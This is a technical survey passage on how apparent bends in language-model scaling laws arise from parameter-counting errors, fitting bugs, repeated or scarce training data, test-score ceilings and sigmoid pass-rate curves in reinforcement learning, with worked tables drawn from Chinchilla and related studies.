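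Pearce and Song assumed that Chinchilla's law was true and used it to generate loss curves for 20 imaginary models in the 2020 study's size range. They then analysed these curves without counting embeddings. Model size appeared to grow as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on which published constants they used, although the true exponents were 0.46 and 0.51. Loss appeared to have a slope of 0.066 or 0.069 against compute, close to the 0.057 that the 2020 study found before its batch-size adjustment. The true slope of the reducible loss was 0.155 or 0.178. (The missing floor also contributes to this difference.)

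So one unbroken law can produce both sets of results. But the calculation assumes that the law holds for very small models, and it may not. The smallest imaginary model has 790 parameters besides its embeddings and about 440,000 in total, a hundredth of the size of Chinchilla's smallest model. Pearce and Song also trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't. Larger experiments by Porian and colleagues suggest that the way parameters were counted was the biggest cause of the disagreement, but not the only important one.

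### How a counting error curves a straight line

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined counting errors more generally by altering the parameter counts of Chinchilla's models and refitting the law.

Suppose that every count is too high by a constant c, so a model with N parameters appears on the chart at N + c. The size term in the loss is A/N^α. To get its slope on the faulty chart, divide the change in its logarithm by the change in the logarithm of N + c:

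apparent slope = α·(N + c)/N

For large models the fraction is close to 1 and the error disappears. For small ones it can be far from 1. Here are the slopes when α is 0.35 and the error is 20 million parameters:

| True model size | 20 million too many | 20 million too few |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 400 million | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 4 billion | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Although the true line is straight, the overcount makes the returns to model size seem to fade, and the undercount makes them seem to improve. Leaving out embeddings is a similar undercount. The number of omitted parameters isn't quite constant, but it grows only about tenfold when the rest of the model grows a thousandfold.

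If every count is too high by the same percentage, the line moves sideways and keeps its slope. If the percentage error grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, the line stays straight but has the wrong slope. A counting mistake can therefore look like a shift, a changed slope or a break.

Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted between 4 million and 40 million from the models' parameter counts, the smallest of which was 42 million. The fitted exponent for model size ranged from 0.199 to 0.481, and the floor from 1.57 to 1.90. Undercounting also made the best number of tokens per parameter appear to fall as compute grew, as the 2020 advice had wrongly implied.

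They checked because the parameter counts published for Chinchilla's models differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the same designs. They refitted the law with each set of counts, and with a third set that nearly matched the published one. The law barely changed and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, so mistakes of this size and kind do not threaten the Chinchilla result.

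### The curve in Chinchilla's own frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own results. When they fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the frontier, the lines gave different predictions. The best model size also seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, so the models they recommended might still have been too large. They left the curvature for future work.

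The floor accounts for at least part of the bend in the loss, which one early interpretation took as a sign that the frontier had begun switching to the weaker, data-limited trend suggested by the 2020 crossing. On Chinchilla's fitted law, the apparent slope of total loss falls from 0.065 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 0.041 at 10²¹, even though the law has no break. Porian and colleagues also saw some curvature and found that a power law with a floor fitted their tuned models fairly well.

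The floor adds the same amount to every model's loss, so it doesn't affect which model is best and can't explain the bend in the best model size. That bend might come from imperfect settings or from a real feature of training that the two-variable law leaves out.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found a separate fault in the fitted law without training any models. It reconstructed about 240 losses from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the same equation to them. The new fit gave the higher floor of 1.82 mentioned earlier and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28.

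The Chinchilla team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. This also explains the implausibly narrow range they reported for the growth of model size, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

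The team made the problem worse by rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The original fit implied that a model with Chinchilla's budget should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20, based on their other two methods. The corrected fit gives about 20, so all three methods now agree. It also changes the frontier's slope from 0.155 to 0.178. For Chinchilla, the original law (with unrounded constants) predicts a loss of 1.92, and the corrected law predicts 1.97. A model that reached 1.97 would therefore appear to break the original law even though it matched the corrected one.

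### When to blame the settings

A bend often just means that the experimenters chose a bad value for a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate or batch size. It is much easier to spoil a training run by accident than to improve it, so a line that bends for the worse is weak evidence of a limit and less interesting than one that bends for the better.

The 2020 case supports the rule, but only up to a point. Nobody can prove that every setting in an experiment was ideal, so a determined believer in the scaling law could blame any disappointing result on the settings. The law would then be unfalsifiable and useless for planning, because it would no longer rule anything out.

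The rule is reasonable when it leads to a claim that an experiment can refute. Someone who blames a setting should name it and predict what will happen when it is corrected. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed learning-rate decay, so Porian and colleagues could test that explanation and show that the decay mattered little. The warmup explanation passed a similar test. It implied that small models were still warming up when they should have finished training. The runs confirmed this, and a shorter warmup moved the exponent by 0.10.

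Experimenters also need a reason to prefer the new settings besides the straighter line they produce. Porian and colleagues chose theirs by looking for the lowest loss in small models. If they had instead adjusted the settings until the exponent came out at 0.50, their agreement with Chinchilla would mean nothing.

Bends that suggest better scaling also need checking, because they too can come from mistakes. For example, undercounting parameters makes the returns to model size seem to improve with scale.

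### One training run is not a scaling law

The loss curve of a single run can look like a broken scaling law even when the settings are good, because it plots the loss of one fixed-size model against training steps. A scaling law instead compares many runs and uses the best result at each budget.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* and found a sharp bend in the loss curve early in every run. On logarithmic axes, the loss falls quickly along one nearly straight line, then much more slowly along another. They call this loss deceleration and measured it with the one-break formula from Caballero and colleagues. They also examined OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

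| Model size | Loss at the bend | Slope after the bend | Cut in loss from ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3% |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 0.023 | 5% |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 0.035 | 8% |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 0.053 | 11% |

The larger models also bent, but generally at a lower loss and with a steeper slope afterwards. Someone who watched only the smallest model might therefore conclude that training had nearly stopped working. There were small exceptions to the pattern, such as the 285-million-parameter model, which bent at a loss of 3.14, slightly below the 472-million one. The final loss fell with every increase in size, from 3.88 for the smallest model to 2.03 for OLMo-7B.

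Mircea and colleagues attribute the bend to conflict between training examples. Early on, an update that improves the prediction of one token often helps with others. Later, gains on some tokens come with losses on others, and the changes mostly cancel out. The change in overall loss is

average change per token × (1 − share that cancels)

During the bend, the share of per-token changes that cancelled out rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself made progress ten times slower. The average size of the change per token fell only from 0.75 to 0.5, a slowdown of 1.5 times. A training method that directly reduced this cancellation, if one could be found, might lower the loss without a larger model.

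## Bends caused by a scarce input: repeated data and lopsided scaling

Even a well-run experiment can produce a bend if one of its inputs stops growing. Under the two-variable law, if a developer adds parameters but no text, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β. Adding parameters alone can't take the loss below this plateau, but the law predicts its height in advance, and more text lowers it. Likewise, the loss of a fixed-size model trained on ever more text levels off at E + A/N^α.

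The bend is hard to notice at first. On the compute-optimal frontier, a little more compute lowers loss equally well whether it goes into model size or data. If a developer starts there and puts all the added compute into model size, loss therefore falls at exactly the frontier's slope at first, then gradually more slowly than on the frontier. The table extends the earlier scarce-input example, which has a floor of 1.70, to a thousandfold increase in compute and adds the slopes of the reducible loss.

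| Compute | Loss, balanced growth | Slope, balanced growth | Loss, text fixed | Slope, text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0.167 | 2.00 | 0.167 |
| 10 times | 1.90 | 0.167 | 1.92 | 0.106 |
| 100 times | 1.84 | 0.167 | 1.88 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 times | 1.79 | 0.167 | 1.87 | 0.030 |

If the developer then finds ten times as much text for the largest model, its loss drops to 1.78, below the old plateau of 1.85.

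### What another pass over the same text is worth

A developer who runs out of text can train on it again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much these repeated passes, or epochs, help. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, two 8.7-billion-parameter models each processed 178 billion tokens. One trained only on new text, and the other made four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

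To extend the Chinchilla law to repeated text, they replaced D with a smaller quantity, the effective data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant R*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses value. Each pass adds slightly less than the one before, and all the passes together can never be worth more than about 16 times the unique text.

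| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Average value of a repeated token, compared with a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 44 | 15.1 | 33% |
| Unlimited | 16 | approaches zero |

Repetition therefore lowers the plateau but doesn't remove it. In the example, unlimited passes would multiply the data term by 16^(−1/3), or 0.40, and reduce the plateau from 1.85 to 1.76. The full law gives a somewhat higher plateau because it also discounts parameters beyond the best size for a single pass.

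The formula cannot represent a rising loss. When models were trained for 44 passes over the data, their loss rose partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss.

Newer measurements match earlier ones for the second pass but show lower values for later passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared them directly with models trained on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. Over eight passes, a repeated token was worth on average about 65% of a new one for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less for those trained on five. The average fell to one half after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) argues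 that larger datasets can be repeated more times, at least in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model.

The high value of early passes fits Liu and Gore's view that training is usually limited by the number of steps rather than by data. The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong replayed each portion of the text several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats out, loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

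A similar bend appears outside language models. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) describes models that predict the forces between atoms, trained for 100 passes on 1% of the available data. Without techniques for getting more out of the limited data, their loss followed a power law against compute in the early passes, then deviated from it as the models overfitted.

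### A formula with an overfitting term

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a law that covers both the plateau and the rise. It separates the number of unique examples D from the total number processed T, which includes repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀, about 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The overfitting part grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique data grows. When h is small and overfitting is negligible, single-pass training follows the Chinchilla law almost exactly. L is the lowest loss on unseen text at any point in the run, so it doesn't include any later rise in loss from training too long.

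For fixed data and unlimited training, the formula gives a best model size:

N* = (α·a·D^δ/(γ·c))^(1/(α+γ))

The constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to the Muennighoff runs imply that the best model for 795 million unique tokens has roughly 590 million parameters and could reach a loss of about 3.05. A smaller model has too little capacity, and a larger one overfits. With ten times the text, the best model has about 3.1 billion parameters and a loss of about 2.63. The floor in the same fit is 2.11, so most of the gap between the plateau and the floor comes from the shortage of text and the limit this puts on model size.

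To test their formula, Bryant and Liu fitted it to part of each dataset, then predicted either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data. On the Muennighoff runs, their formula's typical error was 6.0% for the high-compute runs and 4.6% for the high-data runs, compared with 8.3% and 6.9% for the effective-data law. Across nine datasets, their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests.

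One of the two comparisons the formula lost matters more than the score suggests, because it tested language models on heavily repeated text, the case the formula is for. In that test, the paper's own on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories, the formula's error on the high-compute runs was 18%, compared with 8% for the older law. The fitted parts can be implausible even when the predictions are good. For one set of single-pass runs, the estimated floor was zero, which would make human text perfectly predictable. The formula is useful for forecasting, but its individual terms need much stronger evidence before anyone uses them to diagnose a bend.

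### The plateau depends on the recipe

Bryant and Liu's formula implies that, for any fixed amount of text, the best achievable loss rises once the model passes a certain size. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that better training settings can prevent this rise, at least over the range they tested. When they trained on 200 million tokens with a standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the settings for each size and raised the weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, the loss fell steadily as model size increased.

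Extending that trend to unlimited model size gives a loss plateau of 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 under the standard recipe. Averaging the predictions of many independently trained models lowers the estimated plateau to 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. These plateaus are extrapolations, but an ensemble that was actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

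The three recipes had similar slopes against data, 0.23 to 0.24, and similar floors, 1.89 to 1.96. The improvement therefore looks like a shift, so the saving in text would stay nearly constant as the amount of text grows. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also reports that averaging models reduces the damage from late training and allows more passes before the loss rises.

The stopping point can also depend on which models the experimenters consider. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong estimate that the loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They considered only models trained on at least five tokens per parameter. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) used larger models on the same amount of text (from a different collection) and still saw gains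 at higher budgets. Perplexity fell from 18.48 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to 17.73 at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the model had 2.2 billion parameters and trained for three passes. They also found that strong weight decay cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%.

### What "sub-scaling" turns out to be

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-Scaling Laws*, claim that gains slow down more than the usual laws predict as models and datasets grow very large. They attribute this "sub-scaling" to redundant text and a poor split between model size and data. Their evidence comes from more than 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters.

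To measure redundancy, the researchers grouped similar pieces of text and calculated how densely the groups were packed. The Pile scored 0.64, a version without duplicates 0.56, and a version selected for low density 0.47. Models gained less from additional text when it was denser, which is plausible because a near-copy of an earlier page adds little new information.

The accompanying theory is weaker. It gives performance after n samples of dense text as

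P(n) = P₀·(1 − e^(−β·I₀·n^(−α)))

Under this formula, performance falls toward zero as the model sees more text, because n^(−α) shrinks as n grows. The formula was presumably meant to show that each new sample adds less information, but then the gains have to be added up to get total performance.

Their fitted law for the loss is more informative:

L = 1.372 + 61.9·R_N/N^0.272 + 455·R_D/D^0.289

The correction factors R_N and R_D rise with the number of tokens per parameter but always stay between 1.5 and 2. They can therefore raise a term by at most a third, after which it falls with its original exponent, so they cannot create a new plateau. For a model of fixed size going from 20 to 300 tokens per parameter, the data term falls with an effective slope of about 0.21 instead of 0.289, and then the old slope returns. This is a gradual upward shift that looks like a changed slope.

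Chen, Wang and colleagues also report that the slope against compute falls until training reaches about 50 tokens per parameter. They fitted this slope without a floor, so the decline may be only apparent. From 50 to 1,700 tokens per parameter, the fitted slope stayed near 0.052. This constant slope resembles the parallel lines Gadre and colleagues found for overtrained models.

Some of the curvature may come from looking at single runs, whose loss curves can bend without any change in the scaling law. For models under a billion parameters, the paper used the first quarter of training to predict the rest. Its correction did help with long runs, reducing the prediction error from 2.5% to 0.16% at 500 billion tokens, but the ordinary law predicted slightly better at 5 billion tokens.

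Their comparison of Meta's models involves two different training recipes. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters outperformed Llama 3 with 8 billion, despite the newer model's better data and training methods. The two took similar amounts of compute, roughly 8 × 10²³ and 7 × 10²³ FLOP. But Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter and Llama 2 70B on about 29. The overtraining formula given earlier implies that a ratio as high as Llama 3 8B's requires nearly five times as much compute for the same loss. Meta got a model that is much cheaper to run, and the comparison doesn't show whether scaling had slowed.

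### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. It projects that models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, or earlier with heavy overtraining. The estimate is already adjusted for quality and repetition, so multiplying it by four to allow for four passes would count the gain from repetition twice.

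Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's rule, a developer with four times the compute should train on about twice the text. A developer that used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, as Meta did for Llama 3, and doubled the amount every year would reach 300 trillion around 2028. A compute-optimal model trained on that much text would have about 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train.

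By 2026, AI companies seemed to be looking beyond the public web for data. DonanımHaber's *İnternette veri tükendi, yapay zekâ e-postalara yöneldi*, a Turkish news article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the limit of public web data and that demand for companies' internal messages, e-mails and meeting records had surged. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, published in China in July 2026, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million. Even at a generous 150,000 tokens a book, a million books contain only 0.15 trillion tokens, or 0.05% of the estimated stock, so the companies are probably buying them more for quality than for quantity.

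The shortage is much worse in some languages and subjects. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues note that one filtered web collection has only about 100 million tokens for a language such as Basque or Slovenian. A developer can therefore have plenty of English text but already be on the plateau in Basque.

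Synthetic data, text written by a model, can help even when that model was trained only on the scarce text. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, used it to generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The new model did much better than the first and matched the estimated 3.43 plateau for a single model of unlimited size. They suggest that the procedure works like averaging two models. If so, it gets more out of the existing text but can't add facts that the text never contained.

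Models may also benefit from more repetition if the data is carefully made. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites Phi-4, a Microsoft model that improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic text. But if a developer's need for text doubles every year, even a method that multiplies the effective supply of text by 5.17 postpones the shortage by only about two years and four months.

### Does it matter if the text can't be had?

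Defenders of scaling laws can argue that a bend isn't a break if more data would remove it. Critics can reply that the distinction has no practical value if nobody can get the data.

To show that a shortage of text explains a bend, defenders of the scaling laws have to predict how far a given amount of new text would lower the loss, then add that text, keep the rest of the recipe the same and get the predicted result. A formula with a data term isn't enough. If new text of the same quality failed to lower the loss as predicted, a shortage of text couldn't be the whole explanation. The comparisons between repeated and new text are small versions of this test, and they support the defenders at the sizes tested. To draw conclusions about future progress, the defenders must also show that developers can obtain the text, or a substitute, at a price worth paying.

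Those who call the bend a limit need to show that the leading developers' supply of useful text has stopped keeping up with their compute, that this shortage is holding back their models, and that buying more text, repeating existing text, generating synthetic text and improving training recipes can't together make up the difference. The public web's finite size isn't enough to establish any of this.

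The distinction is useful even if the text never arrives, because it helps a developer decide what to work on. On a plateau caused by scarce text, a method that needs half as much text helps more than another thousand chips. But the defenders can't use the two-variable law to justify a forecast based on compute alone. That forecast can be wrong even when the law holds, because it assumes that text will keep growing too. In the example, extending the compute line a thousandfold gives a predicted loss of 1.79, but a developer with no new text gets 1.87.

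## Ceilings in test scores and in reinforcement learning

Many claims that scaling has hit a ceiling are based on test scores, which cannot exceed 100%. A model's score must eventually flatten, even if its loss keeps falling as the scaling law predicts.

Mistakes in the test lower the ceiling further. If the answer key is wrong for 4% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores only 96%. On a chart of errors against scale, that 4% acts like the floor in a loss curve.

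Researchers often describe scores with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In a simple version, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant. Here the constant is 4:

| Compute | Odds of a right answer | Score | Gain in points | Score if 4% of the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 6% | – | 6% |
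| 10 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 30 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 30 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 14 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 64 to 1 | 98% | 4 | 95% |

The curve looks straight between 20% and 80%, and extending that line gives an impossible 110% at the next step. Someone who saw only the last few rows would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, although the odds improve by the same factor at every step. A flat score near the top of a test is therefore weak evidence about the loss.

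### Jumps that came partly from the metric

Scores can also seem to break a trend by rising suddenly. In 2022, researchers drew attention to "emergent" abilities, where small models do no better than chance at a task but larger ones suddenly succeed. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and others traced some of these jumps to how the tests awarded points.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. At p = 50% the score is 0.1%, at 70% it is 3%, at 90% it is 35% and at 99% it is 90%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough in the test scores. A test that gave partial credit would show that the model was improving all along.

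The metric doesn't explain every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, say that changing the metric removes some jumps, but they cite later work in which breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". Whatever its cause, a jump is real for a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

### Tasks that got worse before they got better

Ian McKenzie and others documented the opposite pattern, called inverse scaling, in which larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks. This looked more serious than a ceiling because increasing scale seemed to make performance worse. But when Jason Wei and others tested still larger models, performance on several of these tasks improved again.

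Scores can follow such a U-shaped curve if models learn a shortcut at a smaller size than they learn the task. Suppose the instruction is to write out a well-known proverb with a different last word. A small model doesn't know the proverb, a medium-sized one knows it and gives the usual ending, and a large one follows the instruction. A chart that stops at the medium-sized model shows only the decline.

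Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found a similar reversal in the computer game Craftax and could examine its cause. They trained networks by reinforcement learning, with rewards for achievements in the game. The larger of two networks did better with 10¹⁴ FLOP of training, the smaller with 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again with 10¹⁵.

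The networks first learned to fight enemies. Later they learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting, which earned rewards but wasn't needed to get in. Zheng and colleagues think that replacing one skill with another needed no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from more practice for the same compute. Each network's achievements in the game fit this explanation.

### How often scores follow a clean trend

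To find out how common such irregularities are, Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They checked whether performance on each task followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. It did on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to follow a clear line, or had no trend.

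The losses of Gadre and colleagues' models followed neat parallel lines, so most of the irregularity in the scores must have arisen in the step from loss to score. This is good evidence that a score can stall or fall while the loss still follows its scaling law.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change which training data looks better. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage. On this test, models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same trend when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on program code, training on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, training on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 and worse when it was measured on code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

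Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks used by both Gadre's team and another study, and showed three where the trends clearly differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The two studies had trained different models and used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models' losses were too close together, while a trend appeared in the other, which covered a wider range of losses.

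The 39% figure describes one set of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasting. Some of the noisy or trendless tasks might look regular with more models or a wider range of sizes, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome the problem. Until then, anyone who wants to forecast a score on a test has to check first whether scores on that test follow a regular trend.

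### Ceilings that depend on size, and ceilings that rise

The average score at a given amount of compute combines well-trained models with badly trained ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead asked how high a score developers can reach with a given pretraining budget. They used results from about 7,000 model versions on six tests. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, and fitted a sigmoid curve to those scores. Then they checked whether models released in the following months stayed under the curve.

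On four of the tests the boundary hardly moved, and between 0% and 4% of the newer models exceeded it. The clearest exception was MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, where newer models with the same pretraining compute kept scoring above the boundary. Taking compute into account improved the forecasts only moderately. The sigmoid missed its target share by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

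These boundaries are ceilings for a given budget, and a larger budget can still raise the score. Zhang and colleagues separately estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model can attain. For the latest models, the estimate was 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that tests knowledge more heavily.

Small models already score so close to 100% on the mathematics test that larger ones can hardly show an advantage, but this doesn't mean that scale has stopped helping. On MMLU-Pro, small models are stuck near 50% and larger ones still do better, so model size is a bottleneck.

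Even the "stable" ceiling rose over the whole period, from 15% to 52% for 13-billion-parameter models on MMLU-Pro, probably because developers now train models of that size on much more text. This raises the models' compute budget but doesn't move the boundary for each budget.

Much of the faster rise in mathematics, from 3% to 94%, probably came from post-training. Models with only pretraining scored far below the boundary in mathematics but close to it on MMLU-Pro.

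Leaked test questions could also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, by testing whether models released after the competition scored higher on it than their results on an older test predicted. They found no statistically significant excess among 90 models, but they couldn't rule out a modest one. The check doesn't show whether leaks affected MATH Level 5.

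### The sigmoid in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model makes many attempts, a program grades them, and the optimizer makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers track the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so they need a formula with a ceiling from the start.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip) on such a formula and on a training recipe they call ScaleRL. With simplified symbols, the formula is

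R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. R_max is the asymptote, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has achieved half its possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. Rearranging gives

(R − R₀)/(R_max − R) = (C/C_mid)^s

The ratio of the gain so far to the gain still to come therefore grows as a power of compute. Far above C_mid, the remaining gain shrinks roughly as C^(−s), the same form as the reducible loss in pretraining, and the asymptote corresponds to the loss floor.

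The distinctions used for loss therefore apply here too. A recipe that halves C_mid reaches every pass rate with half the compute, which is a pure shift. Changing s changes the slope, and changing R_max moves the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues group C_mid and s together as "efficiency", since both affect only how quickly a run approaches its ceiling.

For their longest run, s was about 1.7, so most of the gain came within a fairly narrow range of compute:

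| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.33 | 13% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 98% |

Well above C_mid, another tenfold increase in compute removes about 98% of the remaining gap. In pretraining with a slope of 1/6, it removes only 32% of the reducible loss. A reinforcement-learning run with a fixed model and problem set can therefore make nearly all its possible gains over a hundredfold range of compute, whereas pretraining improves slowly over many powers of ten.

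To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the earliest part. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. They also extended a run with a larger mixture-of-experts model from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and it also followed the forecast closely.

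A power law with a ceiling did much worse. It predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when fitted to the same part of the 8-billion-parameter run, and 74% when the researchers left out more of the early data. A power law resembles the sigmoid only well above C_mid, so fitting it to the steep middle of the curve greatly exaggerates later gains.

### What moved the ceiling and what only changed the speed

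Khatri and colleagues compared changes to the recipe, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Change | Ceiling | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% | Not consistently faster |
| Newer training objectives (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | CISPO was faster in later tests |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
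| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger mixture-of-experts model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model with a sixth of its compute |
| Updating the model while it generates answers | About the same | Much faster |

Longer answers and larger batches look like setbacks in a short run because their benefits appear only later.

The 52% ceiling came from a fault in the setup. One program generated the answers and another trained the model, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. More precise arithmetic reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling, with the same model and the same problems.

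Whether a change moves the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. Starting from the finished ScaleRL recipe, Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions had similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Restoring the DAPO objective lowered s from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly affected the ceiling, and undoing the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Three repeat runs suggested an error margin of about two percentage points for the ceiling, so smaller differences may be noise.

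The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. More compute meant more passes through the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, so part of the ceiling may come from a shortage of new problems. The experiments did not test this possibility.

### Tests of the curve in 2026

Later work suggests that although a sigmoid is easy to fit, its ceiling is hard to find early in a run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of each run, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable.

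They then continued to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for code and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to problems like those used in training, and results on such problems are probably easier to forecast.

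Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's pass rate on its training problems grew in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, and that its accuracy on unseen tasks grew too. The straight line fits because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight. The result is evidence of steady progress over the range shown, but not of how far away the ceiling is.

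Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they trained small models to solve chess puzzles. Most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they too fitted straight lines. A model's pretraining loss predicted its pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A reinforcement-learning curve measured on one pretrained model therefore doesn't reliably show the limit for a better one.

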